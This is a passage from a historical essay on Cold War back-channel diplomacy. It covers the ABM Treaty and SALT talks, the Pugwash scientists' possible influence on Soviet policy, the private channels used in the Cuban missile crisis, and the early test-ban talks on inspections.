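| later fallback | two American, one Soviet | insisted on equal numbers |
| May 1972 (final treaty) | two for each country | agreed |

Moscow quickly accepted the American offer in 1970, but Laird and Packard at the Pentagon regretted it after that summer's Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected missile fields instead of cities. They pressed for four American sites and one Soviet site, and the delegations argued about it for most of a year. The Pentagon then asked to place several short-range interceptors beside every missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept only its site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they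 thought the Soviets would never accept unequal terms. Minutes of a review meeting, released by the CIA, show officials still working out how to answer a Soviet proposal for defences around the two capitals.

Offensive weapons were harder to settle. The talks had stalled by late 1970, according to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020). The Soviets wanted a treaty on missile defence but also demanded concessions on offensive forces that Washington would not make. The two governments had more or less swapped positions since Glassboro in 1967, when Kosygin refused to discuss defences by themselves. Now Moscow wanted to settle defences first, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles at the same time.

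### The Kissinger–Dobrynin channel

Kissinger preferred to deal with Moscow privately. He met a KGB officer named Sedov in December 1968 and January 1969, before Nixon took office. Dobrynin soon became his main contact, and in January 1971 the two men began to negotiate on strategic arms without telling Smith's delegation.

Nixon badly needed a success, because the Vietnam War was dragging on and his approach to China had made no progress by the start of 1971. Kissinger and Dobrynin's agreement, announced on 20 May 1971, gave each side part of what it wanted. The two countries would negotiate a treaty on missile defence, which mattered most to Moscow, and at the same time agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The agreement ended the deadlock over what to negotiate but left the delegations to settle the number and location of defensive sites.

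The channel worked because each man spoke for his leader. A physicist who proposed the same bargain at a Pugwash conference could not have promised that either government would keep to it. Secrecy was also an advantage because officials in Washington leaked constantly. Dobrynin complained in 1969 about the leak of a study by Packard, and Maurer thinks leaks repeatedly damaged Safeguard's chances in Congress.

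Leaving out the experts caused problems, however. Smith learned of the agreement only on 19 May, the day before the announcement. Kissinger had not made clear whether the limits on offensive weapons would cover missiles on submarines, which the Pentagon wanted to include, and the Soviets said they would not. Bringing submarines into the agreement took another year and a secret trip by Kissinger to Moscow in April 1972. In return, the United States accepted a high ceiling. According to Cameron, the Soviet Union could have up to 950 submarine missiles if it scrapped older launchers, compared with 710 for the United States. Smith's delegation would almost certainly have asked about submarines at the start.

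Running two negotiations also let the Soviets try an offer on the delegation after Kissinger had refused it, and the delegation could not have known they were doing so. The agreement might have taken longer without the back channel, but Kissinger could have consulted one or two specialists without giving up much secrecy.

### What the treaty did

Nixon and the Soviet party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned any missile defence of a country's whole territory. Each side could have one site around its capital and another around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Two hundred interceptors could do little against the thousands of warheads that both countries would soon have. The treaty also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A separate five-year agreement froze land-based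 missile launchers at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and limited submarine missiles.

Some of the treaty's provisions reflected the Pentagon's hopes for a better system later. Research remained legal as long as it didn't involve testing banned technologies, and each side could keep developing ordinary ground-based interceptors at agreed test ranges. Either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that its "supreme interests" were in danger. According to Maurer, Defense Department and White House officials insisted on this clause, although the Soviet delegation thought it unnecessary.

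*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, predicts that critics of the two permitted sites would call the defence of the missile field worthless and the defence of Washington useless, and would point out that the Moscow site gave the Soviets some protection against China, Britain and France. Neither country built a second site, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one each. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, but shut that site down in 1976. The United States left the treaty in June 2002 so that it could build defences against smaller missile forces.

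The ABM Treaty probably prevented little construction in its first years, because neither government had firm plans for a defence against a full attack by the other. It mattered more as part of the first agreement between the two countries to limit their strategic weapons, which gave later negotiators something to build on.

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, is much more critical. She argues that the treaty's American supporters wrongly assumed that Moscow reasoned as they did, and cites the continued growth of the Soviet arsenal. She also points out that American withdrawal did not set off the arms race that opponents of missile defence would have predicted, since the United States and Russia agreed in 2002 to reduce their strategic forces. This is good evidence that the Soviet leadership never accepted the whole American theory. But it could have accepted the narrower point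 that a race in missile defences was not worth having, which was all the treaty required.

### The case for the scientists

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista first notes that few people made the Soviet decision. Brezhnev, Kosygin and the members of an arms control commission took the country from the first American approach to the signed treaty. The Pugwash scientists knew some of these people, and the scientists' superiors knew them better. One of those superiors was Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences. He hosted both groups for lunch on the last day of the Moscow meeting and later argued for a policy of deterrence at an important meeting on Soviet offensive forces.

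Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, adds that respect for scientists in the Soviet Union gave them privileged access to its leaders, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups. New ideas had difficulty entering the Soviet system, but one respected person who accepted an idea could do a great deal with it. Evangelista also finds that Soviet officials began to use the strategic argument against missile defence, publicly and in private talks with Americans, while the scientists were promoting it.

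All this makes influence plausible but doesn't prove it. There is very little evidence that any scientist directly urged a Soviet leader to limit missile defences. That lack of evidence doesn't count for much, though, because Soviet policymaking was so secret that hardly any record survives of the advice leaders received from anyone. The official language is also ambiguous, because a government that wants an agreement has good reason to use the other side's terms whether or not it believes them.

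The Soviet Academy assessed the first fifteen years of Pugwash in a draft report to its governing body of 24 September 1972, which is preserved in Millionshchikov's papers and quoted by Evangelista. The report claims that governments used several Pugwash proposals in working out treaties. It lists six treaties, including the ABM Treaty and the agreement on offensive weapons. It says the meetings were valuable because people who knew the problems well could "unofficially inform" the government bodies dealing with them.

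Millionshchikov was in a position to know, and the draft dates from four months after the signing. But he ran the Soviet Pugwash committee and was reporting to the institution that supported it, so he had a reason to exaggerate Pugwash's achievements. The list is also suspiciously long, given that less than five years earlier, at the Moscow meeting, the geochemist Alexander Vinogradov had complained that governments had not implemented a single Pugwash proposal. And the draft does not record who told what to whom, so it cannot fill the gap in Evangelista's evidence.

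Kubbig makes a stronger claim for the scientists than Evangelista does and gives three conditions for their success: they raised an issue just as it was becoming important, built lasting networks, and looked for interests that both countries shared. The first condition matters most for judging their effect, because an issue that is becoming important to scientists is often becoming important to governments for other reasons.

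### Other reasons Moscow might have signed

Soviet leaders may simply have decided that missile defence did not work. Earlier projects had failed, and some internal assessments called an effective system unachievable. If all the leaders' technical advisers were pessimistic by 1970, the leaders lost almost nothing by giving up missile defence and did not need a theory about crises to justify it. If some advisers still expected a breakthrough, the leaders were giving up something they thought valuable and needed a better reason. The surviving evidence does not show which was true. Evangelista thinks misplaced optimism persisted. Much of his case depends on this, because the other explanations are weaker if Soviet leaders still hoped to build a working defence.

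Cost worried the Soviet leaders. Kosygin told Johnson at Glassboro that he was preparing a three-year budget and that people constantly asked him for money he did not have. But at the same meetings he refused to set a date for talks and objected to McNamara's comparison of costs. The prospect of saving money made a limit more attractive but was not enough to produce one in 1967.

Fear of American technology has better support. Cameron calls missile defence the area of greatest Soviet concern, and the Soviets tried hardest to limit it after Safeguard had survived in the Senate. They may well have shared Laird and Packard's confidence in American electronics. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Soviets had given up on missile defence, although they could have thought their own system was hopeless and still worried that the Americans would do better. It also covers only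 the obvious half of the scientists' argument, that an enemy's defences are bad for a country. The American scientists had also tried to show that a country's own defences were bad for it, and the Soviet decision to keep the Moscow site suggests that this half was less persuasive.

Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted better relations and an arms control success. Cameron quotes the historian Vladislav Zubok, who thinks Moscow hoped to turn its growing military power into "the coin of international diplomacy and prestige". By 1970 the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in missiles and could negotiate as an equal, which it could not have done in 1964. These motives explain why Soviet leaders wanted an agreement, but not why they were willing to centre it on missile defence, since leaders who expected missile defence to work would probably have sought a different agreement.

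Finally, the Soviets could hear the argument from officials. William Foster put it to Dobrynin in January 1964. The British foreign secretary, George Brown, raised the subject with Kosygin in London in February 1967, according to an American diplomat's notes in the National Security Archive. McNamara explained it at Glassboro, and American negotiators discussed it for two and a half years at SALT. With so many other sources, Soviet leaders would very likely have learned of the argument without Pugwash.

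Kosygin had reason to suspect that McNamara, as the American defence secretary, wanted to keep the Soviet Union undefended. Soviet scientists such as Millionshchikov and Artsimovich had no such motive, and a Soviet leader could question them in private at length. If the scientists made a difference, it was probably by making a familiar American argument believable. But we have no record of such a conversation, and we cannot tell from Kosygin's reaction to McNamara in 1967 whether anyone later persuaded him, or who did.

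The dialogues spread an American idea, and no evidence has been found that the two groups invented a new policy together. By 1967 the American scientists had made the idea easier for Moscow to accept by including offensive weapons in it. There is less reason to credit the scientists with the wider change in Soviet strategy during the 1960s, from striking first in a crisis towards being able to retaliate, because much of the pressure for that change came from the military.

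### One treaty for several purposes

The scientists' influence in Washington is easier to trace. Wiesner argued against missile defence to Johnson in January 1967. Johnson decided to deploy a system anyway, and Wiesner later attacked the decision in *Look* magazine. In 1969, critics of the cost and the technology came within one vote of stopping Safeguard in the Senate. Anger over Vietnam contributed much to the close vote, so the scientists cannot take all the credit. Still, the vote persuaded Laird and Packard to support strict limits on missile defence, and without their support Nixon might not have proposed any.

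Maurer thinks the treaty succeeded because it served several purposes at once. Smith and the State Department wanted to stop a dangerous technology permanently. Laird and Packard wanted to hold back Soviet defences for a few years while American research continued and Congress became more willing to pay. The treaty gave the first group firm limits and the second group research, a test site and a way to withdraw. The two groups never had to agree whether missile defence was a good idea, because one was focused on the present and the other on the future. In the 1980s supporters of nuclear disarmament adopted the treaty, arguing that large cuts in offensive weapons were possible only while defences stayed limited.

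Historians can describe this bargain in detail because the American papers are available. The Soviet leadership may have struck a similar one, with some members worried about American technology, others about money, and a few persuaded by their scientists. In that case the scientists could have mattered without convincing most of the people who approved the treaty. Even without Pugwash, the two governments would probably have agreed to some limit on missile defence by the mid-1970s, because both had several other reasons to want one. The scientists' most plausible contribution was to speed up the agreement, since people in Moscow had been studying the question for six years when Washington made a concrete offer in April 1970.

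## Back channels between the governments in the Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop further weapons from reaching the island. Six days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade. Kennedy had also privately assured him that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey, a NATO member on the Soviet border.

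Three private channels carried messages between the two governments. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had been meeting a Soviet intelligence officer named Georgi Bolshakov since 1961. John Scali, a television journalist, occasionally had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of the KGB's Washington station. Robert Kennedy also met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The records of these exchanges are weaker evidence that back channels prevent wars than is often claimed.

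### Bolshakov and the missiles

Bolshakov was a colonel in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. *Diplomatic Back Channels Were Once Seen as a Good Thing* (Usdin, 2018) dates his friendship with Frank Holeman of the New York Daily News to 1951, when Bolshakov was working in Washington under cover as a reporter. Bolshakov went home in 1955, leaving Holeman with another GRU officer as a contact, and returned in 1959 as the embassy's press attaché. In May 1961 Holeman introduced him to Robert Kennedy.

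Robert Kennedy and Georgi Bolshakov first talked on a park bench near the Justice Department, according to the journalist Evan Thomas, whose account appears in Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017). Bolshakov recalled Kennedy telling him that the people around Khrushchev would probably welcome "truthful firsthand information". By Usdin's count, the two met more than 40 times in 15 months. Kennedy took no notes, and he and his brother, the president, ignored the FBI's warnings that Bolshakov was a professional spy.

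The channel worked for a time. In June 1962 Bolshakov passed on a private appeal from Khrushchev about the roughly 5,000 American troops President Kennedy had sent to Thailand the month before, and Kennedy agreed to withdraw them. By that summer the Kennedys had good reason to think Bolshakov's messages came from Khrushchev.

In August the president told Bolshakov that he had ordered the military to stop inspecting Cuba-bound Soviet ships from the air, and Bolshakov flew home to brief Khrushchev. On 5 October, according to Thomas's column in Jewish World Review, Bolshakov assured Robert Kennedy that the Soviets would put only defensive weapons in Cuba. Less than two weeks later, American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles there.

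Bolshakov was telling the White House what Khrushchev wanted it to hear, so the message was authorised, but it was false. Thomas writes that Bolshakov sometimes lied, but he may not have known the truth on this occasion. A government can deceive its rival most convincingly through people who believe what they are saying. When Robert Kennedy confronted Dobrynin at the Soviet embassy on 23 October, the ambassador replied that as far as he knew there were still no missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin doubted that even the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had known, although Gromyko had.

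The back channel probably made little difference to the deception, because the White House was getting the same assurances from other sources. In his *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962), Robert Kennedy listed false assurances from Dobrynin, the Soviet news agency TASS and Gromyko. He told Dobrynin that the president had relied on the ambassador's word and on independent intelligence when he publicly called the weapons defensive. The friendship with Bolshakov may have made the brothers slower to doubt these assurances. Robert Kennedy later wrote that Khrushchev had deceived them, "but we had also fooled ourselves."

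The discovery ended Bolshakov's usefulness. Robert Kennedy had promised him a meeting with the president so he could deliver an oral message from Khrushchev, but never arranged it. On 5 November the Washington Post carried a column by Joseph Alsop, a friend of both Kennedys, about a Soviet plan of deception. It did not name Bolshakov but described his summer visit to Khrushchev. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Dobrynin told Moscow that Robert Kennedy must have known about the column in advance or even ordered it.

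### The offer of 23 October

Robert Kennedy had stopped meeting Bolshakov but used him as a back channel once more. On 23 October, the day after the president's speech, Holeman and the columnist Charles Bartlett each went to see Bolshakov at Robert Kennedy's request. Bolshakov reported to Moscow that "R. Kennedy and his circle" thought it possible to discuss trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Thomas treats this as the first hint of the eventual settlement.

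Philip Zelikow, a historian who has edited the secret recordings of President Kennedy's meetings, thinks the offer was a dangerous mistake. He argues in The American Interest that the president had not approved it. On 22 October the president had told his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that he would negotiate about the Jupiters only after the Soviets had agreed to remove their missiles. Robert Kennedy did not mention a trade when he reported to his brother on the evening of the 23rd, in a conversation the president secretly recorded, and he did not raise Turkey with Dobrynin that night. Zelikow allows that Robert Kennedy may have correctly explained that the Soviets had to agree to remove their missiles first, and that the journalists or Bolshakov garbled the message.

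On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters. Zelikow thinks Bolshakov's report was probably a major reason for this, along with a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann that proposed the same exchange. If so, Khrushchev may have believed he was asking for something the Americans had already offered, while American officials saw a sudden hardening of his position. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, guessed that hard-liners in Moscow wanted to block a settlement. The CIA's analysts thought the Soviet leaders expected an American attack and hoped to build up political pressure against it. Neither explanation allowed for the possibility that Americans had suggested the trade.

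The evidence that Bolshakov helped bring the bases in Turkey into the negotiations is only circumstantial. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, told the Cubans in November that the leadership "had not thought at all about the bases in Turkey" until Lippmann's column appeared. Mikoyan was not fully frank, since he was hiding the secret assurance about Turkey from Castro in the same talks. But Khrushchev could have got the idea from the column, in which case Bolshakov's report would only have made it look more promising.

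### Scali and Feklisov

Feklisov, whom Americans knew as Alexander Fomin, had handled the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. He had been meeting Scali, the diplomatic correspondent for ABC News, for over a year, and Scali briefed the FBI after their lunches. On Friday 26 October, Feklisov asked Scali to meet him urgently for lunch at the Occidental Restaurant, near the White House.

That afternoon Scali typed a short note for Roger Hilsman, the State Department's head of intelligence. Scali wrote in *Memorandum From ABC Correspondent John Scali* that Feklisov had asked whether Washington would be interested in a settlement in which the Soviets would dismantle the bases under United Nations supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Feklisov gave Scali his home number so that Scali could call him that night.

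Feklisov's report to Moscow, which Fursenko and Naftali found in the archives of Russian foreign intelligence (*Using KGB Documents*), nearly reverses this account. In it, it was Scali who was frightened. He said that the United States planned air strikes and a landing within 48 hours, and Feklisov answered that the Soviet Union would at least occupy West Berlin. Scali then wondered aloud why Castro could not offer to remove the missiles in exchange for a guarantee against attack. Feklisov took this as a journalist's musing and thought the meeting had been inconclusive.

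Neither man is reliable on who first made the proposal. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Feklisov said that it had come from Scali, but in his memoirs he denied that they had discussed a solution at that lunch, which contradicts his own cable. In Scali's first public account, the promise about future weapons came from Khrushchev instead of Castro. The two versions do agree that Feklisov mentioned a similar Cuban proposal at the United Nations and that Scali could not remember it. Fursenko and Naftali think the two men picked up an idea that was already circulating. U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, had been suggesting it since 24 October.

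The deal did not come from Moscow, whoever proposed it. Feklisov had to explain in his cable who Scali was, which he would hardly have done if his superiors were already using the journalist to reach the White House.

### Why Washington believed the offer

Scali had doubts. In an interview with WGBH, he remembered wondering on the way back why the Russians would choose him and how many other Soviets were having similar conversations around town. He telephoned a friend at the FBI and asked whether Feklisov was important enough to float a real proposal. The friend correctly said he was, but that didn't show that anyone had told Feklisov to float one.

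The president was cautious too, at first. On the telephone that evening he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about reports of a possible deal but called them "rather unofficial and unreliable". He did not mention the letter from Khrushchev that was then arriving, so he had probably not yet read it.

Khrushchev's letter made Feklisov's supposed offer look real. Khrushchev had written that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, "the necessity for the presence of our military specialists" there would disappear. He did not say that he would remove the missiles, but Feklisov's supposed terms included their removal, and Rusk told Scali that the two messages fitted "like a glove". The Americans took them for two parts of one Soviet approach, but the letter had reached the American embassy in Moscow before Scali and Feklisov sat down to lunch. The Council on Foreign Relations'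 *TWE Remembers* calls the match serendipitous. It was less of a coincidence than it looked, because everyone following the crisis already knew of the same bargain from U Thant's suggestion.

Rusk then answered the offer by giving Scali a handwritten note, which said that the government saw real possibilities in the idea and that time was very short. He also allowed Scali to say that the message came from the highest officials. Scali met Feklisov again at 7:45 that evening, in a hotel coffee shop close to the embassy. Feklisov asked repeatedly who was behind the message, because he would look a fool if he passed on something that did not come from the top. He now had an authorised American reply to an offer that his government had never made, and he reported it to Moscow as a new American proposal.

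The conversation did affect American policy in one respect. In his reply to Khrushchev on 27 October, the president listed what he called the key elements of the private letter, beginning with the removal of the missiles under UN supervision. That term was in Scali's note but not in Khrushchev's letter. But the president had other sources for it, and could have written much the same reply without Feklisov. U Thant had urged the same exchange on the American delegation on the afternoon of the 26th, and Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles in his public letter the next morning, though he asked for more in return.

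### How long the messages took

The times in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath* show that the leaders' letters often travelled slowly. The table lists these letters alongside the private messages.

| Message | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's private letter | 26 October, 4:43 p.m. in Moscow (9:43 a.m. in Washington) | State Department, in sections, 6 to 9 p.m.; White House, 9:15 p.m. |
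| Feklisov's report on both talks | 26 October, about midnight in Washington | KGB, 27 October, 2:20 p.m. in Moscow; Foreign Ministry, about five hours later |
| Khrushchev's public letter | 27 October, 5 p.m. in Moscow, by radio | White House, during that morning's meeting |
| Robert Kennedy's message through Dobrynin | 27 October, 7:45 p.m. in Washington | Soviet leadership, during 28 October |
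| President Kennedy's reply | 27 October, 8:05 p.m. in Washington | released to the press at once |

Khrushchev's private letter took eleven and a half hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House, because the embassy had to translate it and send it in pieces. Feklisov's report took even longer. He wrote nothing until after his second meeting with Scali, then waited about four more hours to send the report. He later said he had been waiting for Ambassador Dobrynin to sign the cable, and that Dobrynin refused. Dobrynin replied that the KGB had never needed his signature. In Moscow, the report sat for four hours in the office of the KGB's chairman. By the time the Foreign Ministry received it, Khrushchev had already broadcast his demand about Turkey.

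Both leaders ended up using the news media because it was faster than official channels. Khrushchev accepted the American terms over Moscow radio on 28 October. Kennedy replied to the broadcast before the official text had reached him, as he explained in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* (1962), Dobrynin noted that his instructions had arrived an hour and a half after the radio announcement.

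Broadcasting a message was fast, but everyone could hear it. Kennedy complained on 27 October that because Khrushchev's proposal was now public, he could no longer talk privately to the Turks about the Jupiter missiles, which he considered obsolete. The Turkish government rejected the proposal within hours. The two leaders had no way to send a message both quickly and secretly, a problem the hotline was meant to solve the following year.

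### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin

By the evening of Saturday 27 October, forces in Cuba had shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were recommending a major air strike on Monday and an invasion a week later. The president decided to accept the no-invasion bargain publicly and to deal with the Jupiter missiles in Turkey privately. After the main meeting he gathered a small group in his office. Rusk, taking up an idea from the American ambassador in Ankara, suggested telling the Soviets that the Jupiters would soon be leaving anyway. The group agreed to tell nobody else, and the president sent his brother to see Dobrynin.

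The two men met alone at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. Both of their accounts begin with a warning from Robert Kennedy. He said that the government would have to make decisions within 12 to 24 hours, that it needed a commitment by the next day that the bases would be removed, and that the Americans would remove them if the Soviets did not.

Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy gave different accounts of their discussion of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. According to Dobrynin's cable, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, the ambassador asked about the missiles himself. Kennedy replied that if they were the only obstacle, the president saw no "unsurmountable difficulties". He said the president needed four or five months to arrange the withdrawal within NATO and could say nothing about it in public, because an open concession would tear the alliance apart. But in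 his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy wrote that "no deal of this kind could be made". The typescript also had a sentence saying that the matter could be resolved satisfactorily in four or five months, but someone crossed it out by hand.

The disagreement continued after the crisis. On 29 October Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy an unsigned letter from Khrushchev setting out the arrangement. Kennedy returned it the next day. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reported that he had asked twice whether the president confirmed the understanding on Turkey, and that Kennedy said yes both times. Kennedy refused to put it on paper because the letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He cited the troops in Thailand as proof that an oral promise was good enough. In his own *Memorandum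 for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Kennedy wrote that he had repeated that there could never be a deal, and that Dobrynin had agreed.

Dobrynin's version is more credible. He cabled his account of the first meeting the same night. Robert Kennedy wrote his three days later, on the day he returned the letter and was trying to keep the arrangement out of the files. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit that this was part of the deal". Sorensen had removed the passage when he edited the diary for publication as *Thirteen Days*.

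It is still arguable whether this was a "deal". Rusk wanted his colleague to pass on the news about the Jupiters "only as information", and Bundy later defended their denials as usually true in the narrowest sense. Zelikow also says it was not quite a trade. The distinction hardly mattered to Khrushchev, because he had a promise from the president's brother, with a date, on condition that he kept it secret.

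### What Khrushchev knew when he decided

The Wilson Center's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) contains very brief notes of the Soviet leadership's meeting on 28 October. Near the top, Khrushchev says, "We agree to dismantle the missile installations," then dictates a letter to the president. Dobrynin's message about Robert Kennedy appears only in the notes of the continued session.

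The decision to withdraw therefore seems to have come before the private promise on Turkey. Zelikow agrees, and thinks Khrushchev gave in because he feared further escalation, including an American attack, and that Dobrynin's cable then made him act faster. Khrushchev very probably did have the president's public reply, which the White House had given to the press at about 3 a.m. Moscow time. It contained the promise not to invade Cuba but no concession on Turkey.

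In his memoirs, however, Khrushchev called Dobrynin's report the climax of the crisis and recalled Robert Kennedy saying that the American army might overthrow the president. Dobrynin's cable contains only a milder remark, that many "unreasonable heads among the generals" wanted a fight. The notes are better evidence than a memoir dictated years later, but they don't record times, and the text of Khrushchev's acceptance may not have been final when the cable arrived. If the cable had contained a flat refusal on Turkey, he might have hesitated, but he was unlikely to reverse himself because he thought war was so close.

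Item III of the continued session also lists a telegram from a KGB station chief. If this was Feklisov's telegram, his report did reach the leadership, but too late to affect the decision.

### Whether the deal needed a back channel

Zelikow concludes that the crisis offers "more warnings than encouragement" about back channels. He considers even the Kennedy–Dobrynin meeting to have been the front channel, because the president and his advisers had discussed the message beforehand, the secretary of state had proposed part of it, and Robert Kennedy delivered it to the accredited ambassador alongside a formal letter.

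He is right that the meeting had little in common with the other two, but it was more private than ordinary diplomacy. Neither the allies nor most of the president's crisis advisers knew about the assurance on Turkey. If the president had put it in his open letter, he would have faced a public row with Turkey, and perhaps with the rest of NATO, while he was trying to avoid a war. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (National Security Archive, 2022) credits the secret deal with ending the crisis, and those who share that view can fairly say that this offer needed a confidential route. Rusk could have provided one by calling Dobrynin to the State Department, though Robert Kennedy could speak for the president more convincingly.

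The offer may not have been essential, since Khrushchev had apparently decided without it. The president also had another plan. In 1987 Rusk revealed that, on the president's instructions, he had dictated a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, for U Thant to issue if necessary. It proposed the removal of both the Cuban and the Turkish missiles. The president could then have accepted a UN proposal instead of giving in to a Soviet demand. Nobody knows whether he would have used this plan. On 29 October he told two military commanders that he had decided on Saturday night to begin an air strike on the following Tuesday.

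Zelikow overstates his case when he writes that the administration "could not countenance a trade" on 27 October. According to the official record of that morning's meeting, the president said that they had to face the possibility of one. He worried about going to war over missiles in Turkey that had little military value. The unauthorised offer through Bolshakov was therefore close to what the president was willing to consider. It was dangerous because he did not know about it and could not take it into account when he read Khrushchev's public letter.

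Secrecy also did harm after the crisis. The president told three of his predecessors that he had rejected the Turkish trade, and he edited a magazine article that accused his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, of wanting such a trade. For more than 25 years, most people believed that toughness alone had made Khrushchev back down.

### Familiarity and authority

Robert Kennedy knew Bolshakov much better than he knew Dobrynin. By late October he did not trust the ambassador either, and told him so. When Dobrynin promised that Moscow would never publish the letter about Turkey, Kennedy reminded him that his government had also promised not to put missiles in Cuba. Both leaders still relied on this channel at the end, because the president had sent Kennedy and the Soviet government would act on a report from Dobrynin.

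Familiarity was most useful for getting someone to listen. Scali came to lunch at short notice because he knew Feklisov and could hear that something was wrong, but knowing each other did not help either man tell whether the other spoke for his government. Robert Kennedy's statements about his own authority did not help Dobrynin either. On 23 October Kennedy told him that he had come on his own and not on the president's instructions, although his memo to his brother begins by saying that he had made the points "as you suggested". Dobrynin had to judge Kennedy's authority from who he was and from whether the president later did as his brother had said.

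The three channels connected politicians, journalists, spies and an ambassador, not networks of experts, and the messages were about threats and concessions that needed no technical knowledge. Private experts from both countries happened to be meeting that week but had no part in the channels. Specialists might have been more useful at the United Nations, where officials were discussing how inspectors could make sure nobody could fire the missiles during negotiations. A missile beside its launcher needed only a few hours' preparation. The American delegation thought separating the two might work, but U Thant's military adviser was sure the Soviets would not let inspectors look. On the evening of 26 October the delegation asked Washington to send a missile expert to New York immediately.

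## Unofficial experts as messengers: the test ban and Vietnam

Soviet visitors had just arrived in Andover, Massachusetts, for the third Dartmouth Conference when President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. The conference was one of a series of private talks between prominent Americans and Soviets. Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who had started the series, later carried messages between Khrushchev and Kennedy while their governments argued about a ban on nuclear tests. The governments signed a test ban in August 1963. In 1967 two Frenchmen, brought in through Pugwash, passed an American offer to North Vietnam, but the contact ended after about four months without any talks.

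### The Andover meeting

In an interview with WGBH, Cousins traced the conferences to 1959, when President Eisenhower asked him to find out whether well-informed private citizens of the two countries could hold useful talks. Eisenhower thought diplomats took fixed positions early because they feared that any concession would look weak. Private citizens could explore an idea without risk to either government and tell the diplomats if it seemed promising.

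The first conference met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960, with money from the Ford Foundation. The Americans were mostly public figures and students of foreign affairs, not weapons specialists, and included Walt Rostow and George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow. *US Soviet Amity in Hanover* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1960) quoted a prediction that some people would wonder whether the Russians were hoodwinking yet another group of Americans.

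At Andover the participants watched Kennedy's speech on television. The Americans offered to put the Soviets on the next plane home, but the Soviets chose to stay. Cousins recalled that the meeting then became "a minor clearing house between both sides". Pope John XXIII asked the group to find out whether the two leaders would welcome a papal appeal for the Soviets to withdraw their ships and the Americans to lift the blockade. According to Cousins, Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy thanked the pope but replied that the issue was the missiles and that the United States would destroy them if they were not coming down by six o'clock on Saturday.

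Cousins gave this account more than twenty years later, and parts of it are wrong. He dated Kennedy's speech to a Sunday, but it was on a Monday. He also said the group heard of Khrushchev's retreat on Saturday evening, but Moscow did not announce it until the next day. The Saturday deadline is hard to reconcile with Robert Kennedy's warning to the Soviet ambassador that evening, which gave Moscow until Sunday.

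Even if the messages went back and forth as Cousins remembered, they added little. On 24 October U Thant had publicly proposed the same exchange, in which the Soviet Union would suspend arms shipments and the United States would suspend its blockade. Both leaders answered him much as they are supposed to have answered the pope. The pope broadcast an appeal for peace on 25 October, and *Pravda* printed it. This may have made it slightly easier for Khrushchev to present a retreat as statesmanship, but the leaders reached the settlement through their own letters and through Robert Kennedy.

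The best-known attempt by a Pugwash figure to intervene was equally marginal. Bertrand Russell, chairman of its Continuing Committee, acted on his own in sending telegrams to both leaders. Khrushchev published a long, friendly reply, which was useful to him as propaganda. Kennedy answered that Russell should direct his attention "to the burglars rather than to those who have caught the burglars". Leo Szilard expected war and flew to Geneva. Pugwash had held a large conference in London only six weeks earlier, but it had no way to put a question to both governments within a day or two.

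### How many inspections

The London conference did affect the test ban. Since 1958 the two governments had been negotiating a treaty to end all nuclear tests, and the main obstacle was underground explosions. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a small underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders suspected the inspectors would be spies.

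The table shows how many inspections a year each government would accept on Soviet territory. The figures come from Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Kennedy's correspondence and The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

| | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
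| early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The number of inspections needed depended on how many seismic stations there were. In 1960 Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a network with 21 stations in the Soviet Union would leave about 53 Soviet tremors a year unexplained. Inspecting 30 per cent of them would take 16 visits. Adding four stations, especially in earthquake zones, would reduce the unexplained tremors to 20 and the visits to six. On these assumptions, a government that wanted fewer inspections had good reason to accept more stations.

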